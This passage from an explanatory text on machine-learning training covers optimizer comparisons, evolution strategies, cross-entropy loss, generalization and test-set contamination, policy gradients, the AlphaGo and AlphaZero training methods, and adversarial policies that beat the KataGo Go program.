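*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) uses a common setting, five rounds with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. In the example, scaling turns the strengths 3 and 1 into 0.95 and 0.32, and five rounds take them to about 0.75 and 1.13. Even a scaled strength of 0.01 would reach about 0.70. The result is only roughly orthogonal, but Khona's team got just a slightly lower loss by doing the calculation exactly.

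Training runs that use Muon typically keep the embedding table, the output layer and the normalization weights on AdamW. The argument for Muon's orthogonalization assumes a layer that mixes all its inputs, and an embedding table does not.

### Which optimizer is faster

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford argue that many claims of faster optimizers come from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, which is as large as the gain claimed for several rivals, including Muon. The researchers then tuned 11 optimizers separately and measured how much more data AdamW needed to reach the same loss. The best optimizers all worked on whole matrices, as Muon does, but their advantage shrank as models grew.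 AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data as they did at 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. From that trend, the researchers predicted that Muon would be slightly slower than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models and got a different ranking from Wen and colleagues. At 720 million weights, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower momentum average to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces the noise in the gradient. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to batch size, because the most heavily tuned runs in the Semenov study used small batches, where reducing noise helps most. They also searched a wider range of learning rates at larger sizes.

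Khona's team tested far larger models, up to 72 billion weights, of which 8 billion are active for any one token. They compared AdamW with Muon and with SOAP, which rotates the gradient so that its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, applies Adam, and rotates the result back. Muon and SOAP had lower losses than AdamW and remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. This is evidence against the prediction that Muon's advantage would vanish, but it isn't conclusive, because the batches were much larger than at Stanford and the team matched the size of the updates across optimizers instead of tuning each one separately. The test scores were also mixed. On the largest model, Muon with a doubled batch averaged 63.5% on coding against AdamW's 59.0%, but 80.8% on mathematics against 84.0%.

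An optimizer that learns more per token can still take more hours to train a model. Akhtar's team compared Muon and AdamW on two language models with 18 million and 34 million weights and on two small image classifiers. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs with equal data, but AdamW did 3% to 7% better on language with equal time, because the optimizer step took more than half of the training time with the basic version of Muon. These tests used tiny batches, and Muon's overhead matters less when each step processes more data. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), which proposes a version of SOAP that uses fewer computing resources, gives figures for a model with 760 million weights, with resource use measured relative to AdamW.

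| Optimizer | Held-out loss | Memory for the optimizer | Cost of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.847 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.806 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| SOAP | 2.791 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Muon halves the optimizer's memory because it stores one extra number per weight instead of two. Total memory falls by a smaller proportion, 9% per chip in a test by the developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

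Several large developers have switched to Muon. PyTorch's developers list Kimi K2, with 1 trillion weights, and GLM-5, with 744 billion, among the models trained with it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most of the model, citing faster convergence and better stability. For the next version, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes applying Muon separately to each attention head. It also describes switching the embeddings and output layer from Adam to a method that stores only one number per weight.

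The advantage may not extend to later stages of training. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found nearly identical loss curves for Muon and AdamW in supervised fine-tuning when each used its best learning rate. Muon was also more sensitive to a learning rate that was too high. Muon appears to be a real but modest improvement for pretraining with large batches, and the evidence for the larger claims is weak.

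### Updating without a gradient

All of these rules need a gradient, and backpropagation can supply one only if the score changes smoothly with the weights. Evolution strategies need only the score. The computer makes N copies of the model, adds different random changes to the weights of each, and measures the reward that each copy earns. It then moves the original weights toward the changes that did well:

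w ← w + α × (r₁ε₁ + r₂ε₂ + … + r_Nε_N)/N,

where each ε is a random change before scaling, each r is the reward for that copy after rescaling to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and α sets the size of the update.

For y = wx with w = 0, suppose there are just two copies, with w at 0.1 and −0.1. Their losses are 9.025 and 11.025, so the first gets the higher reward. After rescaling, the rewards are 1 and −1. With ε equal to 1 and −1, the formula raises w by α. The update uses no derivative, but dividing the difference between the two losses, −2, by the distance of 0.2 gives −10, the same slope that calculus gives.

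In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the method to fine-tune every weight of language models with billions of weights. Many researchers had assumed that it could not work at that scale, because each random change tests only one direction out of billions. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the results as competitive with reinforcement learning in many areas, including mathematics, and presents the method as a way to help models solve more problems when they have several attempts. Pretraining is harder because it needs large populations, as *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found, so methods that compare just two copies per update are unsuitable.

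Evolution strategies need no backward pass, which saves memory, and they can use a score that has no slope. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used them to reward a model according to how its answer to a question related to its separate answer about whether it knew the answer. Ordinary backpropagation treats the two answers as independent examples and has no gradient connecting them, but evolution strategies could score them as a pair. Reinforcement learning handles such problems with the policy gradient, which uses the slopes of the probabilities of the model's answers instead of the slope of the score.

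### What the update does not record

In the worked network, one of B's weights rose from 0.5 to 0.532 because its slope was −3.2, the product of −2, 0.8 and 2. An error half as large with an input twice as large would have produced the same slope and change. After the step, the network keeps only the weight's new value, 0.532, and not the error or input that produced it. Momentum and Adam keep averages of earlier slopes, but these averages combine many batches and don't record where any slope came from.

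Simon and colleagues note that an engineer could log every gradient in a run. The log would show how far each weight moved and on which batch, but not whether the change lowered the loss because the model had learned the intended pattern or one that merely coincided with it. If two inputs always have the same value in the training data and their weights start out equal, both weights get the same gradient at every step, even if only one of the inputs is relevant to the answer.

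## Scoring against examples

The most common source of a loss is a collection of inputs paired with the right answers. Researchers call training on such pairs supervised learning. CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, contains 60,000 small color photographs, each with one of ten labels such as "cat" or "truck". For each photograph, the model outputs ten probabilities, one per label, and the loss depends on the probability given to the correct label.

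Unlike those photographs, ordinary text doesn't need people to label it, because each token after the first is the label for the text before it. In "The cat sat on the mat", for example, the right answer after "The cat" is "sat". Attention uses no later tokens when making each prediction, so one forward pass over a 1,000-token passage gives about 1,000 scored predictions. This method, called next-token prediction, lets developers train on trillions of tokens. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same loss and differ mainly in their data. Fine-tuning also leaves the tokens of the user's prompt out of the loss.

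### Cross-entropy

Softmax is the formula that turns the model's raw scores, z₁ to z_K, into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K)),

where K is the number of possible answers. The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer, c:

loss = −ln p_c.

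A language model's loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token. The loss is 0 if the probability is 1, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The logarithm suits text because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum. Lowering the average loss therefore raises the probability the model assigns to the training text as a whole.

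To find the gradient, substitute the softmax formula into the loss:

loss = −z_c + ln(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

The first term has a slope of −1 with respect to the right answer's score and 0 with respect to the others. The second term's slope with respect to zᵢ is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum, which is pᵢ. So the total slope is pᵢ − 1 for the right answer and pᵢ − 0 for every other answer.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is right. The loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. One step with a learning rate of 1, applied directly to the raw scores, gives:

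| Token | Probability | Slope | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (right) | 0.1 | −0.9 | +0.9 | 0.297 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.397 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.197 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.109 |

The right token's probability rises to about 0.30 and the loss falls to about 1.22. The fourth token's probability rises slightly even though its score falls, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. In real training the computer can change the scores only by changing the weights, so backpropagation uses these four slopes to calculate a slope for each weight.

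Cross-entropy also gives a strong correction when the model is confidently wrong. If the right answer has a probability of 0.001, the slope of the loss with respect to that answer's score is −0.999. With a squared error of (1 − p)², the slope would be only about −0.002, so the model would barely change.

### What a low loss on text requires

A model that gave equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. The GPT-3-sized model tuned under μP, described earlier, reached 1.98 on held-out text, the same loss a model would have if it gave the right token a probability of about 14% every time.

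Common words and phrases account for only some of that improvement. Favoring "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" requires grammar. Completing "The capital of Australia is" requires a fact. Completing "Anna is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Carl, so the shortest is" requires a small inference, and a model that splits its probability evenly between two names has a loss of 0.69 on that token. The text is so varied that the model can't rely on having seen each sentence before.

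However, two models with nearly the same average loss can differ a good deal in reasoning. If one token in a thousand depends on an inference of this kind, going from a 50% guess to certainty on those tokens lowers the average loss by only 0.0007.

The loss also measures how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. If 30% of the texts that make some claim get it wrong in the same way, the best prediction gives that error a probability of 30%. After a page full of misspellings, another misspelling is more likely, so giving it a higher probability lowers the loss on average. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out a problem from a well-known coding test from memory and kept the original's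 typo, "examble". Correcting the spelling would have raised the model's loss on that text.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their examples into three parts. They compute gradients on the training set, use the validation set to compare learning rates, architectures and checkpoints, and keep the test set for a final measurement.

Developers need a separate test set because choosing the version with the best validation score also selects for luck. Suppose 20 image classifiers all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors on 1,000 validation images. Their scores will typically vary by about 1.3 points in either direction, and the best will score around 82%. On a fresh test set, that classifier would score about 80%.

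Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) encountered this problem in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* when they trained models on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. One model reached 63.2% accuracy on held-out images during training but finished at 59.8%. They described the benefit of stopping early as only potential, because confirming it would require a separate test set.

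### The random-label experiment

The main experiment by Zhang and colleagues concerned what a good fit to the training set proves. They replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a picture of a cat might say "truck", and trained the same networks with the same settings. These are the results without any of the usual techniques for discouraging memorization:

| Data and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Chance |
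|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet, true | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

The networks could memorize meaningless labels almost perfectly, and it took them only a few times longer than learning the real ones.

This was awkward for the classical theory of learning. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the theory's guarantees depend on limiting how flexible a model can be. If a straight line comes close to all of 100 points, the pattern is probably real, because a line cannot closely fit points that are widely scattered. A sufficiently flexible curve can pass through any 100 points, so its fit is no evidence of a pattern. The CIFAR-10 network had about 1.6 million weights for 50,000 training images, and the experiment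 showed that it was that flexible.

The techniques for discouraging memorization could not explain the good results on real labels either. The CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy was 89.05% with these techniques, not much better than the 85.75% without them. They made a bigger difference on ImageNet, where accuracy was 77.84% with them and 59.80% without, but even 59.80% is far above chance.

### Why the networks still generalize

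According to most explanations since then, training favors simple solutions among the many that fit. The clearest case is a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero. For example, the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might be trained on a single example in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit, but gradient descent reaches (1, 1), the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues described this tendency but doubted that it explained much. When they preprocessed images of handwritten digits for one such model, the size of its solution grew from about 220 to 390, yet its test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

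The architecture may do much of the work before the update rule plays any part. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes research showing that randomly chosen weights tend to produce simple functions. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered a procedure that ignores simplicity altogether and picks weights at random from all those that fit the training data. They proved that its error on new data is, with high probability, at most about

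wdWD/n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here W and D are the width and depth of the network, w and d are those of a smaller network that explains the data, and n is the number of examples. The large network can reproduce the small one in an enormous number of ways, so weights that generalize well far outnumber those that fit the examples but generalize badly. Nobody could run this procedure on a real network, but the proof shows that good generalization need not depend on a clever optimizer.

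No simple pattern explains random labels, which fits the results in *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026). Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different initial weights on the true CIFAR-10 labels and another 20 on a single set of random labels. The networks trained on true labels largely agreed with one another on new images. Those trained on random labels agreed on the training images but made confident, conflicting predictions on new ones. True labels seem to lead different runs toward similar functions, while with random labels the starting weights determine the predictions on new images.

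Memorizing and learning can also happen in the same network. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that networks trained on random labels still learned useful features if the training images were randomly varied, for example by cropping. Only the last layers memorized the labels.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simplicity" often only sounds like an explanation. The classical theorems are about the flexibility of a whole class of models, and the team knows of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to generalization. Madhow and Wang do have a theorem, but it assumes that a small network can explain the data. Why so many real tasks would have this property is an open question, and a good fit to the training examples does not answer it.

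### Wrong labels

Suppose the label in the worked case above was wrong and the second token was correct. The same step would still lower the correct token's probability from 0.60 to about 0.40, because the gradient is computed from the label even when the label is wrong.

Random labeling mistakes do limited damage when many similar examples are labeled correctly. If a fifth of the labels in a group of similar images are wrong at random, the prediction that minimizes the loss still favors the right class. A consistent mistake is worse, because the model learns it as part of the task. A network flexible enough to memorize can also fit individual random mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues randomized a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, their networks fitted every training set perfectly, and the test error rose steadily toward 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

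Similar mistakes can distort test scores. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that a bug in a widely used testing program caused it to mark about 30% of a mathematics test's own reference solutions as wrong.

### Test questions in the training data

A test set measures generalization only if its questions stay out of the training data, which is hard to ensure when those data come from much of the public web. To measure the effect of including test questions, Schaeffer and colleagues added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, to the pretraining data of small language models. Up to 10 copies barely changed the number of correct answers, but around 100 copies raised it sharply. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, because the models had memorized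 solutions without getting better at mathematics.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, found that leaked information can still raise scores after a test is reworded. Each of Singh's 2,048 programming tasks had four possible answers, and the right one depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the question. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Exposure to the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and by 2.8 to 10.3 points on reworded or restructured tasks. This probably differs from the MATH result partly because Singh's models needed to recall one short fact, not a whole solution. Singh's models were also much larger, with 7 billion and 31 billion weights, compared with at most 344 million for the models in the MATH study.

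Leaks also affect recent public models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four pretrained models by letting them continue writing after they had answered a test question and checking whether other questions from the same test appeared. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Counting every reproduced question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 tests from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. But exact copies of questions and answers that were not in the input are strong evidence of a leak.

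### From human text to the model's own output

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the preceding text, most of it written by people. If it gives the right token a low probability, the loss is high, but the next prediction still starts from the correct text. When the model writes an answer, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early mistake may leave it with a context unlike anything in its training data.

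*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the common argument that such mistakes must accumulate. In that argument, each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, so a text of n tokens is free of errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01 and n = 100, that is only 37%. The paper objects that errors are not independent, since a transformer can use the earlier text when it produces each new token, and a small error need not make the rest wrong.

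This dependence can also make a model less accurate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models did better in long conversations, but earlier errors still reduced their accuracy. We would expect this from next-token training, because in ordinary text a run of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

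Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha's team suggests that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at tasks rather than continue a text, or that the models may have worked out each answer afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation.

Another remedy keeps the example-based loss but changes where the text comes from. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes the text, and a second model, the teacher, supplies target probabilities for each next token. The training data then include the model's own mistakes, along with the teacher's predictions of what should follow them. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among recent models trained with this method.

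## Scoring by results: games and self-play

A program can learn a game without examples of good moves, because the rules determine who won. It plays, receives a reward such as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and updates its weights to make winning more likely. Researchers call a model used this way a policy. It gives each possible action a probability and chooses accordingly. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as one game.

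A game program makes its own training data by playing, so each update also changes the games it will learn from next. An image classifier, by contrast, gets the same photographs whatever it predicts. The reward is also much less informative than a label, since a game of Go can last more than 200 moves and yields a single number at the end. Working out how much each move contributed to that number is called the credit assignment problem.

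### The policy gradient

Backpropagation can train a policy on game results because the policy's probabilities change smoothly with the weights, even though the result itself cannot be differentiated.

Suppose a single move decides the game. The policy plays move i with probability pᵢ, and the average reward after that move is Rᵢ. The expected reward is

J = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + …

A change in the weights alters the probabilities but not the rewards, so

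∇J = R₁∇p₁ + R₂∇p₂ + …

The slope of ln p is the slope of p divided by p, which means that ∇p = p∇ln p. Substituting this gives

∇J = p₁(R₁∇ln p₁) + p₂(R₂∇ln p₂) + …

The right-hand side is the average of R∇ln p, with each move weighted by how often the policy plays it. The program can therefore estimate the gradient just by playing. It picks a move according to its probabilities, waits for the reward, and updates

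w ← w + ηR∇ln p

for the move it played. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of methods REINFORCE and showed that its updates follow the gradient of the expected reward on average.

For example, a policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program plays the second move and wins, so R is 1. The slopes of ln p₂ with respect to the three moves' raw scores are −0.5, 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and −0.2. With a learning rate of 1, the update adds these slopes directly to the scores, and the probabilities become 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15. If the program had lost, the update would have subtracted the slopes instead, and the second move's probability would have fallen to 0.12.

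This is the cross-entropy update with the played move as the label, multiplied by the reward. Unlike a label in supervised learning, which is supposed to be correct, the played move is whatever the policy chose, and only the reward indicates whether it was a good choice.

In a longer game, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its moves, including the opponent's moves and any dice rolls. Its logarithm is a sum, as with the tokens of a text, and the terms for the opponent and the dice drop out because they don't depend on the weights being updated. The estimate for one game is then

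R × (∇ln p(move 1) + ∇ln p(move 2) + …).

Training on game results makes every move in a won game more likely, including blunders. This works because blunders occur more often in lost games, but it can take a great many games to detect the difference. If a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, the win rate measured over 10,000 games still has a typical error of half a percentage point.

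### Baselines and value estimates

Much of the noise is avoidable. Suppose all three moves in the position above win. The program has nothing to learn from this choice, yet the update favors whichever move it plays. Playing the first move changes the scores by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, and playing the third changes them by −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8. These changes average to zero when weighted by how often each move is played, so they are all noise. Subtracting 1 from the reward makes each update zero.

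Subtracting a baseline, b, from R changes the update to w ← w + η(R − b)∇ln p. The baseline doesn't bias the gradient as long as it doesn't depend on the move chosen, because the average of b∇ln p is then b(∇p₁ + ∇p₂ + …). This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

A good baseline is the expected result from the current position. The program can learn to predict it, usually with a second output of the same network, by reducing the squared error between the prediction and the actual result. The advantage is the actual result minus this value estimate, so surprising results have the largest advantages, positive or negative, and change the weights most. If the estimate is 0.9 and the program wins, the advantage is only 0.1 and the policy barely changes. If the program loses, the advantage is −1.9.

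### TD-Gammon

A value estimate can also supply a learning signal before the game is over. If a program's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after the next move, the earlier estimate was probably too low. In temporal difference learning, each prediction moves toward the one that follows it. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule used to train the backgammon program TD-Gammon:

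change in w = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ)(∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …),

where Yₜ is the prediction at step t, α is the learning rate, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.5, the error corrects the latest prediction in full, the one before it at half strength, and the one before that at a quarter. After the last move, the real result takes the place of Yₜ₊₁.

TD-Gammon started with random weights and played both sides, choosing the move with the best predicted outcome. Its first games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of steps, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 intermediate units that received only the positions of the checkers reached a good intermediate level. It played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then improved TD-Gammon by adding Neurogammon's handcrafted inputs, such as the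 strength of a blockade. A later version with these inputs lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

### AlphaGo's start from human games

Go was harder for computers than backgammon or chess. AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional champion. The laboratory trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it with the policy gradient in games against itself. It also trained a separate value network to predict the winners of self-played games. This version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a similar one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

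Unlike earlier versions of AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero did not train on human games. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it starts from random weights and is given only the rules, the board's grid layout and the board's symmetries. One network produces both the move probabilities and the value estimate.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The network on its own makes a quick guess about the best move, and a tree search improves on it by looking ahead. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations for every move. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average value found after that move so far and U is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few visits:

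U = cP√(total visits)/(1 + visits to this move).

P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant. With c = 1 and 100 visits so far, a search over three moves might look like this:

| Move | P | Visits | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.3 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.2 | 10 | −0.2 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

The next simulation follows the second move. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the average for each move on the path. By the end, the better moves usually have the most visits. If the moves receive 320, 1,200 and 80 visits, their search probabilities are 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05.

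Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The current best network plays 25,000 games against itself, with a search before every move. For the first 30 moves it picks moves in proportion to their visits, so that the games differ, and after that it plays the most visited move. Random noise added to the network's probabilities gives every move some chance of a trial.
2. The rules determine the winner. The program stores each position with its search probabilities, π, and the final result, z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
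3. The computer draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and uses gradient descent to lower the loss (z − v)² − (π₁ ln p₁ + π₂ ln p₂ + …), plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part trains the value estimate v to predict the winner. The second is a cross-entropy that trains the move probabilities to match the search.
4. Every 1,000 steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

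In the example, the cross-entropy pushes the raw scores by π − p, or −0.30, +0.45 and −0.15. The result of the game doesn't directly affect these numbers, but it does affect the value estimate, which guides later searches. Each position has its own target from the search, so a blunder in a won game doesn't necessarily become more likely. This is a large part of why AlphaGo Zero could learn from long games without the noise of the plain policy gradient.

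In a three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of influence and territory. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Search remained important even after training. On its own, the larger network that DeepMind trained for 40 days had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 when it used search. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time.

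Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. It predicted expert moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Self-play therefore did better than imitation, but this doesn't show that starting from human games does harm, since the network trained on human games got no self-play afterward. AlphaGo Master, which combined a human start with the same learning algorithm, beat top professionals 60–0 online and then lost 89–11 to the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. But Master also used handcrafted inputs, so its loss doesn't show that the human start did harm either.

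### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with a separate network for each game. It allowed for draws, made no use of Go's symmetries, ran 800 simulations per move in training, and always generated games with the latest network instead of testing each new network against the best so far. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as the first program to be both general and strong.

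*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported the final results, from longer matches than those in the 2017 preprint. The table combines these results with those of AlphaGo Zero.

| Run | Self-played games | Steps × batch | Time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 700,000 × 2,048 | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
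| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 3.1 million × 2,048 | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 700,000 × 4,096 | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 700,000 × 4,096 | 12 hours | Won 91.2% against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | – | 700,000 × 4,096 | 13 days | Won 61% against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

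The game counts for AlphaZero come from the preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The Go run it describes lasted 34 hours and used 21 million games, so the 21 million figure does not apply to the 13-day run.

The short training times depended on large amounts of hardware. AlphaGo Zero's network trained on 64 GPUs. For AlphaZero, 16 of Google's second-generation TPU chips trained the network, while 5,000 first-generation chips played the games that supplied the training data. AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading chess engine, were built for different hardware, so their match could not be a perfectly fair comparison. Still, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it came out ahead even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

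### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by a refined version of the same procedure. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo.

Each opponent started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. The team trained the opponent only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. In its tree search, the opponent used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run KataGo on any position but did not use its weights. A random player would lose every game against a superhuman one and learn little, so the team began training against an early KataGo checkpoint, moved to later ones as the opponent's win rate rose, and then gave KataGo more search.

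The first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer scoring rules. A hand-written restriction on passing stopped this completely. The team then trained a second opponent against the patched program, and it exploited a more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

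This second opponent won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of its games against the original KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Despite these results, it otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

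People can copy the strategy. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the game records and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

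### How the defenses fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. Soon the original attack almost never worked. After further training, however, the attacking program won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. In one of the two, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, a transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board. The table gives the win rates of newly trained opponents.

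| Defense | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
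| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped. The attacker that won 81% at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096, and learning to resist any fixed attack took little computation. But a new attacker could usually find a variation that worked, often with a small fraction of the computation used to train the defender. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks the defender could train against.

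### What self-play leaves unscored

In self-play, the loss is computed only on positions from the program's own games. Two copies of KataGo were unlikely to build a ring and attack it in this way, so the network could misjudge such positions without losing games or being corrected. The random opening moves and added noise broaden the data, but only around the program's usual play. Matches against other strong programs don't reveal the error either if those programs also avoid these positions.

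Tseng and colleagues reached a similar explanation by elimination. One of KataGo's developers had suspected that the convolutional network was the cause, because it might assess the safety of a group of stones using a local rule that fails on large rings. But a program that used a transformer also lost, which counts against this explanation. The vulnerable programs were all trained by self-play, and practicing against a single opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses may discourage exploration.

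That can't be the whole explanation, though. The later versions of KataGo did train on ring positions, and the nine-round defender played 18% of its games against attackers, yet both still failed on rings of a slightly different shape, which a human player would see as almost the same. The networks seem to have learned the particular rings they saw without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues don't settle whether the cause is this kind of self-play or deep learning more broadly.

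### Games with hidden information

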